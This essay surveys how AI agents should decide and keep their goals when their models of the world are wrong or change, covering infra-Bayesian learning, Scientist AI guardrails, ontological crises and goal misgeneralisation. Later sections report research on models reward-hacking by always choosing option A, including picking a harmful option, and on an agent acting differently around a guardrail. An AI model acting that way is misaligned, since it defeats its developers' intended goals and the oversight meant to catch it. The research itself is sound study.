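Updating needs care. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, or on "red or yellow", whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/3, so you prefer the first. Someone then draws a ball and tells you that it isn't yellow. If you condition every distribution on this, the probability of black could be as low as 0, while that of red is at least 1/3, so you would want to switch to the second bet. But yellow would have won either bet, so learning that the ball isn't yellow seems a poor reason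 to switch.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by recording, for each distribution, what it would have gained in the cases the evidence has ruled out. If there are $b$ black balls, the first bet is worth $b/90$ from black plus $(60-b)/90$ from yellow, which is 2/3 for any $b$. The second bet is still worth only 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent keeps its original plan.

### Learning which partial hypothesis is true

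In Kosoy's framework, the agent faces an imaginary adversary. In each round the agent picks an action, the adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and the agent sees the outcome. Let $V^*$ be the best worst-case reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

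This is a modest standard. If the residents always go to the beach, a planner who keeps every red light at 30 seconds has no regret, even though she could have saved about 4,600 seconds a day.

Kosoy proved that, for a broad class of linear problems, an algorithm can keep regret growing only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. Appel and Kosoy improved this bound for problems with many unknown parameters. They also proved a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for tasks with several steps, where the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring other factors, the new bound is 1,000 after a million attempts and the earlier one is 10,000. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

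Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped by improving their regret bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes each action can lead to, and picks the action whose worst guessed outcome is best. The guess starts out too narrow, which makes the learner optimistic. If the results fall far enough outside the guess, the learner widens it. Otherwise, the learner gets roughly the reward it expected. It never has to learn about possibilities that the adversary doesn't use.

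The special case requires actions and outcomes to each range over a ball and the hypotheses to be linear equations. If the outcomes range over a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that always works is very unlikely to exist. For now, a real agent can have a fast method only if its hypotheses are very simple.

### The price of caution

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a small infra-Bayesian agent and tests it on choices between two levers. In one test, the first lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every pull. The agent always pulls the second lever. It doesn't switch even if the first lever repeatedly pays more, because someone might be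 making that lever look attractive as a trick.

Aryal and colleagues call this correct, and it is if the agent knows only the two ranges. But Appel and Kosoy's results suggest a less cautious design. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the list also included the true hypothesis "the first lever always pays at least 0.6 on average", such a learner would eventually average about 0.6 or more.

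In another test, one lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents did. Regret here is how much worse an agent does than the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
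|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian with a good prior, and it did much worse in the mostly safe worlds. The better lever gives 0.4 more reward per pull, so pulling the worse lever 99 times would produce a regret of 39.6. The median doesn't reflect the Bayesian's few catastrophes, but even if each of those runs had a regret of 960, the highest figure reported, they would add only about 14 to its average regret. Worst-case caution is therefore worthwhile when the agent has little idea how common traps are, but it loses a lot of reward when the agent has a reasonable estimate.

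### Penalising distance from the listed models

A less extreme rule lets the agent consider distributions outside its list but give them less influence the further they are from it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive such a rule from axioms about preferences. The agent has a set $Q$ of models that it takes seriously, such as a government's climate models, and fears that none is correct. In the version that is easiest to calculate, it values an action $f$ at

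$$V(f) = \min_{p} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D(p \,\|\, q) \Big\},$$

where $u$ is utility and $D$ is the KL divergence, here in natural logarithms. The agent looks for the distribution $p$ that makes the action look worst, but must add a penalty for the distance between $p$ and the nearest model in $Q$. For a finite positive $\lambda$ this simplifies to

$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big] \Big\},$$

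so the agent needs to calculate only with its own models.

The weight $\lambda$ measures how much the agent trusts them. Suppose a conservationist values a successful release of the moth at 10 and a harmful one at −20. One of her models puts the probability of harm at 5%, and the other puts it at 10%. Uprooting the cactus by hand is worth 5 for certain.

| $\lambda$ | Value of releasing the moth | Choice |
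|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 7.0 | Release |
| 50 | 6.0 | Release |
| 20 | 4.0 | Uproot |
| 10 | −0.7 | Uproot |
| 1 | −17.7 | Uproot |

With an infinite $\lambda$, she trusts the models completely and uses the worse of the two. When $\lambda$ is 20, the probability of harm under the minimising distribution is 33%. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the value approaches −20, the worst outcome her models allow.

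Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give a version that averages over the models, weighting each by the agent's credence that it is the best approximation to the truth. If she thinks the two models are equally likely to be the best approximation, releasing the moth is worth about 5.4 when $\lambda$ is 20, and she should release it. Much of the caution therefore comes from using the worst model rather than from doubting all of them. In statistical estimation, *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) identifies conditions under which the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate is still optimal even with such doubt.

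The axioms don't determine $\lambda$, so the agent must judge how wrong its models could be, much as it must when deciding how far to temper Bayes' rule.

### Wrong probabilities and missing concepts

This penalty can make someone guard against an outcome that is unlikely under their models, but not against one that all their models exclude. The governor who paid a bounty for cobras was certain that it would work, so any distribution that allows more snakes is infinitely far from his model. At every positive $\lambda$ he therefore values the bounty at −1 and doing nothing at −2, and he pays the bounty. If he had given the breeding disaster, with its payoff of −5, even a one in a million chance, a $\lambda$ below about 0.2 would have stopped him.

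A credal set can help more. The governor can count snakes, so he could adopt the hypothesis that with a bounty the population might end up anywhere from 0 to 2 on his scale. The worst case is then −5, so he refuses to pay, even though he hasn't thought of people breeding snakes. This helps an agent that expects to be missing causes, because it only needs to describe the possible results.

But he has no good reason to be vague about the bounty alone. If he is equally vague about doing nothing, the worst case without the bounty is also a population of 2. The payoffs in the story fit a loss of 2 per unit of snakes and 1 for the bounty, so the worst cases are −5 with the bounty and −4 without it. He would refuse the bounty, but he would also refuse any other scheme that costs money if he were this vague about its results, including schemes that work. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity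 Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if an agent allows for too many kinds of error, there may be little of value to say about its decision.

Neither rule helps with outcomes the agent can't describe. Before 2004, a conservationist trying to protect the Costa Rican butterfly that turned out to be ten species could have prepared for the lowest possible number of butterflies, but not for losing nine of the species while that number stayed the same, because she had no variable for it. She could have added "something else" to her list of outcomes. But if she gave it a low enough value and thought any action might lead to it, a worst-case rule would rank every action equally.

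### What Scientist AI needs from its theories

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would answer questions by weighting those theories by their Bayesian posterior probabilities. As a guardrail for an AI agent, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

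Proponents of Scientist AI argue that it would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings it closer to that solution. More computation does make the system better at calculating the posterior, but the posterior itself may still be wrong. The agent that gave odds of 800,000 to one for a false hypothesis about a fair coin had calculated its posterior perfectly. More computation would bring the system closer to the truth only if it also let the system consider theories it would otherwise miss.

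A guardrail can work even if none of its theories is exactly true. If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, a theory that puts the chance at 2% is false but safe to use, because it overestimates the risk. The method that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses a pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It would be enough for the list to include one such theory that keeps enough credence as data come in. This is a much weaker requirement than having the exact truth on the list, and partial hypotheses in Appel and Kosoy's style might meet it. But ordinary data may contain little evidence about rare harms, so predicting everyday events well wouldn't show that the system had such a theory.

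The requirement is hardest to meet when the guardrail monitors an agent as complex as itself, which is the grain-of-truth problem again. Bengio and colleagues suggest having Scientist AI predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This prevents self-fulfilling predictions. But an agent may behave differently when it knows which actions the guardrail allows, so predictions about a world without the guardrail could underestimate the risk.

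Scientist AI would also need a concept of harm that still applies when its theories change. It could predict deaths without knowing every way an action might kill people, just as the governor could have worried about snakes without thinking of breeders. If its concept of harm depended on another concept that its new theories lacked, it couldn't use even a correct posterior to decide which actions to block.

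## Translating a stated goal into a new ontology

An agent that states its goal in one ontology and then adopts another has to work out what the goal now means. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms aren't fundamental. Its formula for the goal still refers to atoms, which its new model may not contain.

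Designers could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because designers want an agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its inputs may tamper with them.

### Matching two models

De Blanc's method applies to ontologies simple enough to write as small machines.

1. Write each ontology as a finite set of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each sensation in each state.
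2. Choose a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. Choose a second map that goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it needn't be a true inverse.
3. Score the two maps by how well each model can simulate the other. To simulate a step in the new model, for instance, the agent translates its state into the old model, takes the step there and translates the result back.
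4. Adjust the maps to make the total error as small as possible.
5. Value each new state at the average utility of the old states it maps to.

If 0 marks the old model, 1 the new one, and $D$ the KL divergence summed over a matrix's columns, the total error is

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

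(De Blanc's printed formula has extra factors in the terms for sensations, which make the matrices the wrong shape to multiply. This version follows his description in words.)

He gives one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program found this map:

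| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it maps to | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The match between old and new squares is much rougher in the middle. To simulate a step left from new square 4, the agent translates it as old square 3, steps to old square 2 and translates back. It reaches the correct square, new square 3, with a probability of only 0.27.

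The last row of the table shows a less convenient goal, old square 2, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new ontology, no single square fits both descriptions. The method gives full value to the square one step from the left end and about half to the square two steps from the right end. A programmer who chose old square 2 because it was two steps from an exit on the right would want the agent on new square 3.

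The result also depends on the search. De Blanc's program started from random values, found several local optima and kept the best of ten runs. The problem is symmetric between left and right but his solution is not, so its mirror image is a different map that fits exactly as well. Suppose the agent valued old square 2 at 1, old square 3 at −1 and the ends at 0. On de Blanc's map, the new middle square is worth 0.503 − 0.496 = 0.007, so the agent would rather stand there than at an end. The mirror-image map makes it worth −0.007, which reverses the preference.

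States that look and behave alike cause a worse problem. Suppose the agent's model includes a box that the agent can never open, which contains either diamond or glass. Swapping these two states changes none of the model's predictions. The method could therefore translate "diamond" as "glass" even if the new model were identical to the old one. This follows from de Blanc's requirement that the translation depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states.

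He calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large ontologies, and hopes that others will find something better.

### The diamond maximiser

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky studies the same problem using an agent with a seemingly simple goal. This agent, a diamond maximiser, makes as much diamond as physically possible. *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the website Arbital, which he helped to found, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. It also allows the agent unlimited computing power, but nobody knows how to write the program even with that allowance.

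Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. The second difficulty arises with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis. Its hypotheses are programs that predict what its camera will show. One may contain a perfect model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in it.

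The programmers could restrict the agent to hypotheses they understand. *Ontology identification* gives an example in which they know only the physics of 1900. They allow the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms, label carbon as type 6, and tell it to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to four others. Then they run it in our universe, where it soon sees evidence of nuclei and quantum effects.

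The commonsense response would be to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. This agent can't do that, because none of its hypotheses contains protons. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a huge computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer. It isn't obvious what this would lead it to do in the real world.

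This agent illustrates the objection that an agent whose prior and utility function share one ontology never leaves it, and so never has an ontological crisis. Such an agent may become more confused, or it may model its observations using the parts of its existing ontology, but its utility function still applies. De Blanc's agent has a crisis only because something other than its own updating replaces its model. The objection seems right about ideal Bayesians, but it doesn't make them any safer, since their designers still don't get the diamonds they wanted. It also doesn't cover agents that learn concepts missing from their hypothesis space, as people do and as any agent with limited computing power may have to.

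### Rebinding the terms

Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains this rule with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. When its scientists discover that heat is the disordered movement of particles, some of the species despair, concluding that the universe contains no warmth, only particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead conclude that warmth was particle movement all along, and value that movement as they used to value warmth.

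The rule doesn't require an agent to keep every theory it has held about its goal. If the species had come to believe that the valuable thing about heat was a fluid called caloric, it should start again from what it felt about warmth before it had the theory, rather than search physics for the nearest thing to caloric. Arbital leaves open how far back to go. Many people's belief in human rights developed partly from religious claims that others now reject, and few of those believers would want to discard the belief for that reason.

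The rule works best when there is one obvious Y. In the nineteenth century, chemists could recognise carbon by the way it bonds and by its atomic weight of about 12. Carbon-14 bonds the same way but has two extra neutrons and weighs about 14. It is unclear whether a diamond maximiser built before anyone knew about neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon, much as Newton's "mass" could refer to either of two quantities. *Diamond maximizer* resolves this by allowing any number of neutrons, but programmers in 1900 couldn't have written that clause. *Ontology identification* compares the problem to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. Knowing every fact about chimpanzees' brains doesn't settle how much to care about them, so redefining "person" in terms of parts of the brain is partly a moral decision.

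The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them. If it knows programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may have lost the concept of a programmer too. *Ontology identification* suggests giving the agent a description that doesn't depend on one theory's vocabulary. To find carbon in diamond, it could look for things made of six of one kind of part, six of a second and six of a third, with each thing bound to four others like it in a tetrahedral pattern. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. But writing this description requires knowing about protons, neutrons and electrons, so it would help with the next change in physics and not with the one that the programmers of 1900 faced.

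### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always followed. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and then restart or replace it. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

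Armstrong gives a formal version in *Technical model refinement formalism*. A model consists of some features, the situations it covers and a probability distribution. A refined model has a map $q$ from some of its situations to the old ones. If $R$ is the old reward function, a new one, $R^*$, has to agree with it wherever the map applies:

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e)).$$

The reward function splinters if there isn't exactly one natural way to do this. For an AI that is supposed to prevent deaths, there are at least two:

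| Patient | Penalty for a stopped heart | Penalty for a brain that won't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Dead, by any nineteenth-century test | −1 | −1 |
| Having a heart transplant | −1 | 0 |
| Brain-dead, with a machine supporting breathing | 0 | −1 |

The two penalties agree on the first two rows, the only ones the old model covered. Whether the goal splinters then depends on what counts as "natural", which Armstrong explains only as some kind of naturalness or simplicity. Without that requirement, every goal would splinter, because there would always be another candidate, such as a penalty that ignores hearts stopped in operating theatres on Tuesdays.

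Even so, this is an improvement on de Blanc's method, which always produces an answer, even when a concept has splintered. His map split the middle square almost equally between two old squares, and taking an average hid the split. If the police AI averaged the two penalties in the table, it would treat every heart transplant as half a death, which nobody believes. *Ontology identification* advises against such averaging and would have the agent ask the programmers which reading they meant.

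### Concepts that are certain to translate

An agent would be better off stating its goal in concepts that any later theory can express. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which an agent can be sure that it has found such a concept.

Suppose Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree on the probability of everything they might see. They explain what they see using different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that they account for everything the two parts have in common:

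$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Alice's latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that she could work it out from either part alone. Let $H(Y \mid Z)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about $Y$ once someone knows $Z$. The theorem is that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural:

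$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) = 0 \ \text{ for every } \Lambda^B \iff H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2) = 0.$$

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, so the value Alice works out from $X_1$ is independent of the value she works out from $X_2$. But the two values are always equal, so they must be constant, which means Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can work it out from either part.

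Temperature is a good example. When a gas has settled down in a closed container, any fair-sized region of it has nearly the same temperature. Once someone knows that temperature, the exact state of one region reveals almost nothing about a region some distance away. Any theory that makes the same predictions and explains what the regions have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it never mentions atoms, so de Blanc's agent could have kept a goal stated in terms of temperature.

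These conditions rarely hold exactly, but the theorem allows for error. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_1$ bits, measured by KL divergence, and each part alone leaves up to $\epsilon_2$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2$ bits. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then does the same again. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The tosses are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_1$ is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

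How an agent divides up its observations greatly affects how natural a variable is. Suppose a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.7, with equal probability. If each part is a single toss, the bias is far from natural, because one toss leaves 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Less than a millionth of a bit remains if each part is 100 tosses.

The error bound is also an average, which is a weakness when the latent is part of a goal. An uncertainty of 0.12 bits about a yes-or-no question could mean an error rate of about 1.6%. That may be fine for conversation, but an agent that searches for the most rewarding action could choose mostly from the 1.6% of cases where the translation is wrong. The agent may also create situations that neither model has covered. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) finds, for its own class of models, that agreement on observed cases extends to new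 ones only with further assumptions about how the two are related.

Naturalness also doesn't help to choose between two readings of an old word. Physicists could measure either half of a large diamond to learn how much carbon-14 the whole stone contains, if the carbon is well mixed. They could therefore translate both "diamond" and "diamond without carbon-14" into a later theory, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the goal was about.

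### Ontological crises in people

Most people who learn that they are made of particles go on wanting what they wanted before. Wei Dai discussed why in a 2012 post, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. The robot then crashes because its utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, and the new model doesn't provide one.

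Dai thinks people avoid this by never completing the upgrade. They keep an everyday model that contains themselves, other people and inert matter, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. This makes it easy to be selfish, since a person only has to treat the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of which particles it was. Dai calls the human arrangement clever but doubts it would work in a future where minds can copy themselves or merge.

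LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example. Dai considers it a mild case at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is very similar to a world of just people and matter. He is probably right about most believers, who usually had other reasons to be kind. But someone whose only moral principle was to obey God would have no principles left. *Rescuing the utility function* gives such a person three options: to despair, to find the nearest thing to a god and obey that, or to go back to the feelings that made God's commands seem right. Yudkowsky expects most people to prefer the third.

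According to one reply to Dai's post, something that turns out not to exist is much harder to deal with than something that turns out not to be fundamental. Diamonds still exist after protons are discovered, but if a goal refers to the ether or to a god who doesn't exist, the new ontology contains nothing for it to refer to.

People's goals can also splinter without any change in their theories. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* mention a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. When Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s, such a person could no longer be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia all at once, and may never have had to consider which mattered most.

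The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the wish to survive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body, and that both people who wake up have his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him. But if only one half had survived the operation, he would have counted that as survival, and it would be strange if the success of both amounted to death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, such as memories and intentions that carry over, rather than identity. These connections can vary in degree, and they can branch.

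Parfit in effect made those connections the new object of the wish to survive. He found the result consoling, and said he cared less about his own death and more about other people. He also considered the view that, if there is nothing more to identity than those connections, nobody has a reason to care specially about their own future. He thought one could defend either accepting or rejecting it.

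The concept of a self may fit AI systems even less well, since many copies of one model can run at once. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, worries that AI systems may come to identify with a single running copy and fear its end only because people shape them to resemble humans.

### Whether one translation is correct

Part of this question has a factual answer. An agent that translated "temperature" as "pressure" would be making a mistake, and anyone could show this by comparing the two models' predictions. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation may extend such facts to whole systems of concepts. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the theory implies that there is roughly a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. This still depends on further assumptions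 and on the agents agreeing about some observations, such as instrument readings, as *Condensation and Relevance* points out.

Such results could show which concepts a new theory makes available, but not whether a diamond maximiser should count carbon-14. The reason for wanting diamonds might settle that. If the programmers wanted cutting tools, the isotope would hardly matter. If they wanted something permanent, carbon-14 would be a poor choice, because half of it turns into nitrogen in less than 6,000 years. A utility function normally leaves out such reasons, so designers who expect their concepts to change should record why they chose a goal along with the goal itself.

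If the reasons behind a goal don't settle how to translate it either, there is probably no fact about which translation is correct. Someone who stopped caring about warmth after learning about particles would be just as consistent as someone who came to value moving particles. *Rescuing the utility function* accepts this, and appeals only to what a person who hasn't yet decided would find more sensible. One of its tests asks what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth. The test gives a clear answer for warmth but not for carbon-14, because someone who grew up knowing about carbon-14 could have included it in their goal or left it out.

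Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on this subject usually choose examples with a fairly obvious resolution, and offers one that its author doesn't know how to resolve. Dai suggests that human values may have no principled translation, because evolution put together the model in which people hold them. Another reply to his post argues that there are more likely to be too many acceptable translations than none.

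If that is right, an agent doesn't have to pick one translation straight away. It can keep several and act where they agree. A police AI that kept both definitions of death would still investigate a fatal stabbing, but would ask somebody before it arrested a surgeon. It could do this only because its designers had given it a definition to reinterpret, and an agent that acquired its goal in training may not have one.

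## Goals learned in training when the learner's concepts change

Most AI systems have no written utility function to translate. Developers reward the behaviour they want, and training adjusts the system so that it behaves that way more often. Any goal that results can involve only distinctions the system draws during training. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each diamond it collects, but it can't tell diamond from glass and the training rooms contain no glass. It will learn to collect clear stones. If it later learns the difference, it will have the concept its developers had in mind, but training will not have linked any reward to that concept.

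Learning goals in training can go wrong in three ways. The system may pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training. It may come to understand things that the people rewarding it can't check. Or, if it infers what people value by watching them, it may get those values wrong because it has a wrong model of how people make decisions.

### Rewards that fit more than one goal

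The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin.

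Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system, placed in new conditions, competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues stress that a goal can misgeneralise even if the developers specify it perfectly.

A character running right often bumps into the coin, so the score alone can hide the problem. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained this way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

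Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The system must earn little of the intended reward, and its behaviour $\tau$ must be easier to predict on the assumption that it is pursuing some reward $R$ than on the assumption that it is following some routine $d$ with no goal:

$$\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ gives the prior credences. This test can show that a system has a goal, but it can identify the goal only from among those the researchers thought of. Langosco and colleagues considered that their network might be heading for a tall wall instead of moving right, and ran further experiments that favoured "right".

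Similar failures occurred in mazes. A network trained with cheese always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another network was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it often collected them all before opening the remaining chests. A third network learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time by one count. Nothing in its training determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape. This is the same problem as in the carbon-14 example, except that here there was no written definition to reinterpret.

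More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the replication that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. With the cheese, the network kept using location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. But developers can vary the coin's position only because they already distinguish "coin" from "right-hand end", and they can't deliberately separate two things that they have no concepts to tell apart.

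Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to detect or offer more frequent rewards. They compare this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have had it as a goal. Learning the concept has led very few biologists to try to maximise their number of descendants.

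### Newer cases in language models

A language model that already has the right concept can still learn the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice arithmetic problems whose correct answer was always option A. They then tested these models on new problems with the answers shuffled, and compared them with models trained on shuffled answers.

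| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, after training on shuffled answers | 67% | 82% |
| Correct, after training with the answer always A | 26% | 31% |
| Chose A, after training on shuffled answers | 33% | 26% |
| Chose A, after training with the answer always A | 99% | 94% |

The affected models could often still do the arithmetic. In 29% of answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% of those from the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the written reasoning contained the correct number but the model chose the wrong option, usually A. When a language model judged the reasoning instead, the figure for Qwen2.5-3B was 66%, so the true rate is uncertain.

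The training procedure may explain part of this. In its first stage, the models had to answer with a single letter, without showing any working. A model too weak to solve the problem that way could reliably earn reward only by choosing A. The two largest Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, which fits this explanation, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, so size isn't the only factor.

The habit of choosing A spread to questions on unrelated subjects and to a choice between a harmful option and honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This result comes from a single prompt, and the model seems to have chosen by letter, regardless of content. Further training on shuffled answers removed the habit in some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the unrelated questions.

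OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in a commercial product. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward that trained it happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. But as these mentions became more common under it during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. The reward was partly at fault, so this isn't purely goal misgeneralisation, but it shows that behaviour a model learns from a reward in one setting may spread to others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews a more worrying version, in which training a model on narrow material such as harmful advice makes it misbehave much more broadly.

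### Why early goals persist

A system that develops better concepts may keep pursuing the goal it learned with the old ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to reach objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. They trained most of the networks on one object and then on another. They then offered each network pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

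The networks had fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. After training on a second goal, networks still valued features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the networks valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

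A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the probability $p$ that a network goes to an object is a logistic function of the value it places on the object's colour plus the value it places on its shape. The reward then raises each value at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. When the network has no preferences, $p$ is 0.5 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If it already values red enough to reach a red cross 95% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475, so its value for crosses grows only about a fifth as fast. A system that already earns nearly all the reward using an old concept may likewise place little value on a better one it learns later.

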